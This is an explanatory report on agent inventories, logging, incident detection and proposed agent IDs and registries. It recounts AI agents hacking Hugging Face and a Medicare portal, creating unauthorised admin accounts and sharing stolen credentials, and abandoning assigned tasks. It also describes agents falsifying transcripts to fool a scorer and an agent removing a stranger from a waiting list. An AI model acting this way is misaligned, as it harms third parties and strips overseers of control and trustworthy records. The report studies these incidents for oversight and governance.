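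The link to a person was weaker at OpenAI. Many of its research workloads used the same credential to reach a shared store of software packages, so a request with that credential could have come from any of them. The agents also assigned work to one another. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent. An access token that names each agent in a chain of delegation would not have recorded this, because the agents passed the work along in notes rather than through an authorisation server.

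However, someone launched each of these agents, and someone paid for the computers. This attribution is coarse, but it identifies an organisation that can answer for them. The systems that receive an agent's requests can also require a person's approval for particular actions, such as cancelling another customer's place.

### A fixed job

A printer listed in an inventory will still do the same job a year later. In June, an OpenAI agent had the equally routine job of researching public spending on medicine, and an inventory would probably have put it in the lowest risk class.

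Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to describe how an OpenAI agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data without authorisation. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

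The Medicare agent was arguably still doing its job, though by forbidden means, but some of the ExploitGym agents abandoned their assigned tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the reasoning of one: "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Others collected access and information that might be useful to the group. METR found that some volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own exercises. An inventory entry that read "tests hacking ability in isolation" would have been right on 7 July but badly wrong by 11 July, and a monthly review would have missed the change.

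Written limits didn't stop the agents either. Their instructions allowed only one way of solving each exercise, and agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope but then joined it.

The purpose field is still worth filling in, because a monitor needs a record of what an agent is meant to do to compare its behaviour with. A request for a government server's non-public files looks suspicious only if somebody has recorded that the agent should be reading published statistics. But purpose is a poor basis for the risk class. To judge how much harm the Medicare agent could do, a reviewer has to know what it can reach, and an agent with internet access can reach every badly protected website.

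### Readings and effects

The gym agent's work probably cost little. Removing a stranger from a waiting list may take one short request, which would look much like an ordinary booking on Andrew's bill. The Medicare access happened between about 4 and 5 am on a single morning, and OpenAI found it only by reviewing what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs.

A meter that counted successful exercises would have shown nothing unusual while the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents attacked largely to find clues about how OpenAI would score their answers, and OpenAI says this didn't improve their scores.

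Usage volume did expose an unauthorised account once. On 4 July, four days before the main message board appeared, agents used OpenAI's software store so heavily that it stopped working, and the resulting alert led staff to the account. Metering can therefore still catch agents that generate heavy usage, but it will also flag other heavy users. METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of model access in their six days, and on a spending chart they might well have been mistaken for the source of the emergency.

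### Credentials and the record itself

On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. The agents had also shared the credentials of Hugging Face users among themselves. Disabling the credential on an agent's inventory entry is the simplest way to stop the agent, but it works only if the agent has no other credential. The entry won't list credentials that the agent created or found, so an administrator also has to search the systems that issue credentials and remove every account without a known owner.

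The agents also tampered with the record. OpenAI keeps a transcript of each agent's reasoning and actions. Many agents wrongly expected an automated scorer to read it and worked on ways to make it misrepresent what they had done. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and found false entries in at least 96 of them (about 7%). All were small, obvious tests, and in the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. METR found no agent that had managed to change a transcript afterwards, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden tampering. A hash chain would not have prevented entries that were false from the start.

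Other gaps had more ordinary causes. The transcripts missed a little under 10% of the agents' activity on the message board, apparently in part because resets of the agents' working environments had wiped recent entries. They also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated these and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained enough access that they could feasibly have deleted messages, although METR considers it unlikely that they did so to any important extent.

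Many transcripts ran to millions of text tokens, so the investigators gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR says that people could not have done the work in the time available. The investigators took a while to notice some of the reading agents' mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the reading agents had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have caught them if they had.

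The best protection against an agent that falsifies its own records is a second record kept by someone else. In a later account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said it recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions by matching logs that the agents had left on an outside computer with logs from its own platform.

### Who found out, and how late?

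In July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during evaluations (Markovic, 2026, *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*). *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) dates the events to April.

Markovic mainly discusses a data breach in Spain. In September, the Spanish data protection agency announced that it had received its first report of a breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent. The agent changed personal data and viewed invoices, according to The Straits Times' *Spanish data watchdog publicises first AI agent-linked data breach report*. The agency did not name the organisation or the model. All the information it published came from the organisation's notification, which the agency was still reviewing.

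| Case | Who found or reported it | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face's own monitoring, within days | OpenAI identified its agents' involvement on 20 July |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI, in a review of old runs, by 12 August | OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 83 days after the access |
| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic, which disclosed the events itself | 30 July, at least three months after the earliest event |
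| Spanish organisation, date not public | The organisation itself | The agency announced it on 14 September |
| Gym waiting list | Andrew, because the agent told him | Nothing suggests that anyone told the stranger |

(The Medicare dates are in Australian time. The access took place early in the morning, when it was still 18 June in the United States.)

Gaps in registration explain little of this delay. OpenAI and Anthropic are well-known developers that were running their own models, and OpenAI's logs were good enough to reconstruct most of what happened. A public register of both companies and all their models would probably not have made any of the dates earlier. Registration looks more relevant to the other two cases, since nobody has publicly identified whoever used the agent in Spain, and nobody keeps an inventory of the assistants people run at home. But an attacker wouldn't register,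 and the gym could presumably have found Andrew through his booking.

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events but still wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, "We do not know which model powered the attacker's agents." The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its investigation. The two companies made the connection only by comparing records.

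The most common failure was not reading the records in time. In late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw agents using a message board. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the ExploitGym test, and they advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the software store failed, responders found the unauthorised account and took the store offline, but the tests resumed two days later. The leaders of that response didn't know how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Somebody had looked at relevant evidence each time, but apparently nobody with the authority to stop the tests had connected it.

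Reading a small sample of transcripts might have helped. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 1,200 used the board, 6% of the transcripts would show traces of it. A random sample of 50 transcripts would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.94<sup>50</sup>) of including at least one of these. On the first evening, when only about 50 agents had found the board, a sample of the same size would have had roughly a 12% chance. OpenAI would have had to repeat the check every day and use software for most of the reading.

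In the Medicare case, up to 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI documented the access internally, and at least 29 more before it told anyone in Australia. It then emailed an address for security tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours until the daily check. The Prime Minister's office learned of the access nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The government's systems hadn't detected the access, and Cyprus Mail reports that the official investigation will examine why.

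### Tests and ordinary use

The OpenAI and Anthropic cases are poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would do something similar. OpenAI turns off some safeguards during such tests to measure what a model can do, and says that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. An estimated 30 to 40% of the exercises also can't be solved in the permitted way, which encouraged agents to look for other routes. The Medicare agent was also an internal one without the usual safeguards.

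The other two cases happened outside the laboratory, but they don't establish a trend either, as the Spanish agency acknowledged about its own case. The Spanish case probably involved a human attacker, which Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* infers from the agency's statement that the agent served "as an instrument". That leaves the gym booking as the only one of the five cases in which an agent went beyond an ordinary user's request.

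But records are probably worse in ordinary use. OpenAI had transcripts of its agents' reasoning and could afford outside experts to study them, while Andrew had some messages on his phone. A small company whose agent misbehaved might be closer to Andrew's position. We also know only about cases that somebody found, and the Medicare case was found because OpenAI went back through old runs.

### Doesn't ordinary software do the same?

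An engineer who runs cloud services might find much of this familiar. The furniture maker's web shop may run as three copies at night and forty during a sale. The cloud platform starts and stops them automatically, just as a backup program deletes old files at 2 am. Engineers list the service once in the inventory instead of listing every copy, let the platform report how many copies are running, and issue each copy a short-lived certificate through a system such as SPIFFE. Malicious software has been stealing passwords and erasing logs for decades, so security teams already know to send copies of their logs to a separate machine.

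The engineer could add that some of OpenAI's mistakes were ordinary, such as sharing one credential among many programs. OpenAI concludes that least privilege, separation between systems and strong authentication remain as important as ever, but that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. The Spanish agency says that AI makes existing methods faster, larger in scale and more adaptable, rather than creating new threats. The agency's advice, reported in ITPro's *Spain says it has seen first AI agent hack*, includes protecting accounts and keys that have excessive permissions, which any security consultant could have recommended ten years ago.

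The engineer is right about copies and unattended running. A company that manages its cloud software well already has most of the tools it needs to count its agents and give them credentials.

The comparison is weaker when something blocks the program. If the backup program can't open a folder, it records an error and stops, or tries the same request again. Its programmers wrote the steps it can take, and a reviewer can read them. An agent chooses its next step as it goes, so a refusal may lead it to try another route. The Medicare agent went to the portal after failing to get data elsewhere. In ExploitGym, the agents that looked for help were mostly those that were stuck. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board.

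A computer virus also uses whatever access it finds, but somebody wrote it to do so. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face or enter the Medicare portal. A program with a legitimate owner and an approved goal may now pursue that goal through any access it can get, by steps nobody chose in advance. The Spanish case probably had a human attacker, so it fits the older pattern better.

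Unpredictable behavior can be rare. Most of the tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents never used the message board, but METR counted 533 that were active on it before and during the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. A company that tests one instance of an agent a few times before release could easily see nothing wrong, and later find hundreds of instances misbehaving together because they had met in the same place.

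Administrators should therefore treat a refused request differently when it comes from an agent. An administrator can usually wait until Monday to deal with a backup program that can't open a folder, but if the expense agent makes a dozen failed attempts to open the suppliers' bank details, somebody should pause it within the hour and find out what it was trying to do. The Spanish agency warns that response procedures designed for manual attacks are too slow for agents. The attack on Hugging Face took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

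## Would identifiers and public registries for agents work?

Hugging Face noticed the July attack within days but didn't know whose agents had carried it out. Much smaller businesses have the same problem whenever an unfamiliar agent visits their website. They can block it, but they usually can't find out who runs it or ask that person to stop it. The company behind the agent may have an excellent inventory and complete logs, but outsiders can't read them. Some researchers, companies and politicians therefore want each agent to carry an identifier that anyone the agent deals with can check.

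### What an agent's ID would contain

In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed instance IDs that consist of an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes. The attributes are any facts that might help somebody decide whether to deal with the instance, or help them investigate it later.

Suppose the furniture maker sells tables through its web shop, and a customer sends a shopping agent run by a company called Larch. A simplified ID might look like this:

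```
identifier:     larch-shopper-4:7f3a91
run by:         Larch Ltd, reports@larch.example
system card:    larch.example/shopper-4/card
certification:  tested for payment errors, 3 October 2026
incidents:      larch.example/shopper-4/incidents
parent:         larch-planner-2:c20e55
```

Every instance of this shopping agent shares the part of the identifier before the colon, and the part after it is unique to this session. The system card describes the system's abilities, tests and known faults. The parent is the instance that started this one. Here it is a planning agent that is furnishing the customer's flat and has sent other agents to other shops.

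The parent link is meant for cases such as telephone fraud. One agent could start dozens of others, perhaps at different providers, and have each call potential victims. If the phone company recorded the agents' IDs, police could follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police could also trace internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

Larch also needs rules for when an instance counts as new. Chan and colleagues suggest giving each new chat a new ID but keeping the old ID when a user reopens a saved session, because its earlier behaviour is still relevant. Users can avoid having two sessions linked by copying the text of one into the other. Larch could detect this by comparing the text of each customer's sessions, but this is intrusive and may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

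Different parties could see different attributes. The shop could see Larch's name, while only a public authority with a legal reason could learn the customer's name.

### Three ways to fake an ID

Chan and colleagues consider three attacks:

| Attack | At the furniture shop | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Somebody intercepts a real ID and removes the link to past incidents | Encrypt the connection, as most websites already do |
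| Forged ID | A fraudster writes an ID and claims that Larch issued it | Larch signs its IDs with a private key, and a trusted third party confirms that the matching public key is Larch's |
| Genuine ID on another instance | A fraudster copies a real Larch ID and attaches it to a different agent | Bind the ID cryptographically to what the real instance sends |

A signature on the ID alone doesn't stop a fraudster from using a copy, because the copy includes Larch's genuine signature. Larch could instead sign each request together with the ID, the shop's address and the time. A fraudster who copied the ID would then have no valid signature for a new request. Chan and colleagues suggest adapting existing standards for binding information about origin to content such as images.

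### What a valid ID can't prove

If all three defences work, the shop knows that Larch issued this ID for this instance. It still has to decide whether to trust Larch, and even an honest company makes mistakes. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card. A genuine ID linked to that card would have led to outdated information.

Independent certification doesn't necessarily help. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. The worst sites probably had the most to gain from a certificate.

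An agent can also change after it passes a test. Larch's agent may read a hostile instruction on one website and still have a valid ID when it reaches the next. A third party could search the agent's whole history for such instructions just before a purchase, but that third party would then see everything the customer had told the agent.

People can also lend their IDs, or use them to buy something for a person who couldn't get one, as adults buy alcohol for teenagers. A fraudster who managed to copy an ID could get its owner accused. Chan and colleagues worry that innocent users wouldn't have the money or expertise to show how the system had failed, and advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive.

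### One agent visits a shop

Larch's agent asks the web shop for the price of an oak table. The shop's software fetches Larch's public key from larch.example and uses it to check that the signature was made for this request and this shop within the past few minutes. If the check fails, the shop treats the agent as an unidentified visitor.

The signature shows that the request came from whoever controls larch.example. But anybody can buy a domain name for a few pounds, so a fraudster at larch-shopping.example could pass the same check. The shop therefore looks up the domain in a register of organisations, which gives Larch's legal name, a contact for complaints, and whether the registration is still valid.

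The shop lets identified agents order up to £2,000 of furniture. Unidentified agents can browse at a limited speed, but a person has to confirm their orders. The table costs £1,400, so the shop accepts the order and stores the agent's ID with it.

Overnight, the agent misreads the confirmation page and orders the same table 29 more times, for a total of £42,000. The shop blocks instance 7f3a91 but continues to serve Larch's other customers. It sends Larch the ID and the order times. Two other shops report agents with the same parent, so Larch stops the planning agent as well and tells the customer. Without an ID, the furniture shop could still have blocked the agent, but the planning agent would have continued to send faulty agents to other shops.

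The last steps depend on Larch reading the reports it receives and acting on them. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal went unread for more than a day, and a small company might take longer. Larch would also have to filter out false reports, which a competitor could produce in large numbers with its own agents. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2025 that requiring people to identify themselves when filing reports might reduce this problem.

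Their 2025 paper treats IDs as one part of a larger set of shared systems for agents, comparing them to traffic lights and speed cameras for drivers. Another part would be a standard way to undo an agent's actions. The shop could cancel the 29 extra orders at little cost if it hadn't started on the tables. But if shops always paid for such cancellations, Larch would have less reason to prevent mistakes. Requiring Larch or its customers to pay for insurance would leave them with some of the cost.

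### Schemes in use and on trial

Several companies have built parts of this process. The simplest is a signed web request. With Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address and signs each request, so that a website can check which operator sent it. Cloudflare, whose servers handle traffic for many websites, can check the signatures for its customers. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025.

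Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on the same kind of signature and adds Visa's approval. According to The Straits Times, it is meant to help merchants tell legitimate agents from malicious bots. The signed request also shows whether the agent came to browse or to pay, and can include details that let the merchant recognise an existing customer.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol records what the customer authorised. A customer who is present signs a record of the exact goods and price. One who is away signs instructions in advance, such as "one oak table, no more than £1,500", and the agent may buy only what they allow. Such a record would have helped the furniture shop prove that the customer wanted one table, not thirty.

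Other schemes use the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as wikipedia.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Infoblox and GoDaddy (2026) support two complementary proposals. DNS-AID lets a company publish in its DNS records where to find its agents and how to connect to them. The Agent Name Service (ANS) gives each agent a unique name under a domain its operator already owns, along with a certificate that proves the agent's right to the name. In a proof of concept, GoDaddy links the customer to the agent through domain names, certificates and public logs.

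| Scheme | What the shop can check | What the shop still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Signed web requests | Which operator signed the request | Whether the operator is reputable |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Whether Visa approved the agent, and whether it came to browse or pay | Whether somebody has hijacked this particular session |
| Agent Payments Protocol | What the customer authorised | Whether the agent has caused trouble elsewhere |
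| DNS-based schemes | Which domain the agent belongs to, and whether its certificate is valid | Whether the domain's owner is honest |

A shop could use several of these together, since each covers a different part of the visit. None of them alone gives the shop a full ID that includes the agent's past incidents and parent instances.

GoDaddy, which sells domain names, makes the largest claims. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, its chief strategy and legal officer, Sine (2026), describes a hypothetical supplier that secretly buys the agent its customers use to choose suppliers. The supplier keeps the agent's domain and software the same but nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. Sine says ANS would let businesses verify who operates an agent and whether its ownership or software has changed.

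This seems too optimistic. If the supplier bought the whole company that runs the agent, the same legal entity could keep the domain and nothing in DNS would have to change, so somebody would have to report the sale to the registry. A check on the software helps only if it covers the model's instructions, because the new owner could change the agent's recommendations with one sentence.

The number of competing proposals is a more immediate problem. Infoblox workshop slides published by the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU, 2026) list 11 proposals under the main internet standards body that are based on DNS or depend on it, as well as others that don't use it. An agent with an ID from one scheme could arrive at a shop that only recognises another.

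### How many agents identify themselves now?

Staufer, Feng and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, using public information and correspondence with developers. For 21 of the 30, they found no documentation that the agent disclosed by default that it was an AI. Some agents were designed to look like human visitors so that websites wouldn't block them.

Safety information was just as scarce. Developers had published no internal safety test results for 25 of the agents, and no information on third-party testing for 23. Some may have run tests without publishing them, but an ID can only link to published results, so the fields for test results would have been blank for most of these agents.

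The index describes agents as of the end of 2025. More of them may sign their requests now, because Visa and Google introduced their protocols only that autumn.

### What governments have decided

Singapore has discussed a national registry in the most detail, but it hasn't decided to build one. On 4 November 2026, Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament, proposed that the government consider a national digital identity system for agents, including an open registry where anyone could check an agent's identity and permissions. She compared the system with Singpass, which Singapore's residents use to prove their identity online. According to Biometric Update, she also wanted the registry to connect with other countries' systems.

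Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, replied that the government would work with industry to find out what works, and provide common standards or infrastructure where industry couldn't fill a gap alone. The results would inform its assessment of whether a national registry is needed. (GovTech's internal registry, which covers only public agencies' own agents, is a separate project.)

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, is running the main trial with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google to see whether DNS can identify agents across platforms. In October, the four companies demonstrated Chain of Trust, a design they developed with IMDA to verify agents during transactions between independent platforms. A demonstration by the companies that built the system is a reasonable start, but it can't show how well the system would withstand fraudsters.

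China has a national standard on how agents connect with one another, and Estonia has a plan for agent identities. The ITU has a focus group on the subject, but such groups pass their findings to the ITU committees that write standards, so a registry that a shop could consult is still some way off.

### Would the dangerous agents register?

Someone who wants to commit fraud with an agent won't apply for an accurate ID. They can run an open-weight model privately, with no deployer to issue or withdraw an ID.

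Websites and phone companies could refuse agents without IDs, but they would first have to tell agents from people. The usual test is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. AI systems can increasingly solve these puzzles, so an agent could claim to be a person and avoid the requirement. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack would also have been very unlikely to disclose their IDs voluntarily.

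IDs should work better for faults than for attacks. The man whose agent removed a stranger from a gym waiting list wasn't hiding, and neither was the company behind the agent's model. If the agent had carried an ID, the gym could have reported the problem to whoever was able to stop the agent. As more honest operators give their agents IDs, businesses can also concentrate their checks on agents without them.

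Reports from businesses could help even with agents that have no ID. If somebody runs an agent on a private computer, no provider sees what it does, but the shops it visits do. Several reports of the same behaviour might reveal a pattern, though they wouldn't necessarily identify the person running the agent.

### Anonymity and control

IDs would make some people easier to track. If the customer's agent used one ID for a year, shops could compare records and learn what she buys, reads and worries about, much as advertisers follow people with cookies. Thieves could look for agents that often make large payments and place hostile instructions on the websites those agents visit. Chan and colleagues also warn that political groups could try to influence particular agents and, through them, their users.

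An agent's ID could be used to identify its user even if it doesn't include the user's name. The deployer may keep a database that links each ID to a customer account, and a thief could steal that database or a government could demand it. People who use an agent to contact a journalist or research an illness have good reasons to want anonymity.

A new ID for each session would make tracking harder but would also erase the instance's history of incidents. For ordinary shopping, it would probably be best to attach the history to the system as a whole and let the session ID expire. The shop would learn that Larch's shopping agents sometimes order too much, but not that this customer's agent did so last month. When an agent manages a company's payments for years, its own record matters more and the company has less claim to anonymity.

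A trusted intermediary could also hold the user's identity and release it only under set conditions, as internet providers do in some criminal investigations. Chan and colleagues considered this option in 2025 but left open who should be able to request the information, and when.

Large companies could use IDs to shut out competitors. An agent developer might refuse to recognise IDs from a rival scheme, or stop an agent from taking its good reputation elsewhere, just as a restaurant can't move its reviews from Yelp to Google. People who run their own agents might have to switch to a large provider to use ordinary websites. Sine warns of "private silos" in which one company's agents work best with its preferred shops and payment services.

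GoDaddy has a commercial interest in this argument too, but DNS has an advantage over a registry owned by one payment company because many competing companies sell domain names. A business in a dispute with one of them can usually move its name to another. ANS is now a project of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software, which further limits GoDaddy's control.

Even an open system can be hard to fix once everyone depends on it. The protocol that internet networks use to exchange routes for traffic doesn't verify them, so in 2008 a Pakistani internet provider that tried to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it down worldwide. A verifiable version of the protocol exists, but network operators have been slow to adopt it, partly because it helps only when many others adopt it too. A government would therefore take a risk by requiring one agent ID scheme before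 anyone has tested it under attack.

### A registry of what?

Almost all entries in a public registry of instances would be for agents that had stopped running. If Larch ran 2 million sessions a day, each lasting ten minutes, it would add 730 million entries in a year. Only about 14,000 of its instances would be running at any time, so by the end of the year fewer than one entry in 50,000 would be for a running agent.

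Storing the two parts of the identifier separately could avoid this problem. A public registry could list Larch and its shopping system, which change slowly, while Larch kept the list of sessions and looked one up when somebody reported it. The registry would need one entry for the shopping system instead of hundreds of millions. But a shop would depend on Larch to keep session records honestly, so the law would have to say how long Larch keeps them and who may demand them.

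### Why would an honest operator register?

Registration takes time and exposes a company to complaints, so operators need an incentive to register. Websites could let identified agents make more requests per minute, skip CAPTCHAs, or use a simpler interface that is less likely to confuse them. Simpler interfaces were a stronger incentive when agents struggled with pages designed for people, which is one reason the 2025 paper called this approach time-sensitive.

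Payment companies and insurers could give operators a financial reason to register their agents accurately. A bank could allow larger payments from agents with IDs, or make it easier to reverse their mistakes, and insurers could charge less for systems with a good record. A legal duty on its own mostly gives operators a reason to do the minimum.

Website encryption is an encouraging precedent for agent IDs because it became normal without a central authority to enforce it. Browsers began warning users about unencrypted sites, and Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, made the necessary certificates easy to obtain automatically. A similar service could issue IDs to people who run their own agents, so they wouldn't need a large provider. The comparison is limited, because a browser can check a website's certificate instantly, but nobody has agreed on which facts about an agent should make a shop turn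 it away.

Companies that fear bad publicity will also hesitate to report their own agents' incidents. Aviation addresses this with confidential reporting, which lets the whole industry learn from a mistake. Agent operators could report minor faults the same way, but a shop that has lost £42,000 needs to know who is responsible.

Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with IDs in 2024, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people. They suggested that services slow down instances without IDs but still let them in. Governments might require IDs for large transfers, where financial institutions already have to check their customers' identities.

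This is a sensible place to start, because a missing ID does the most damage there and the loss of anonymity is smallest. A business with little money to spend should probably begin with approval limits and a way to cancel an agent's orders, because these work even if no other company adopts them, while an ID is of little use until the businesses an agent visits can read it.
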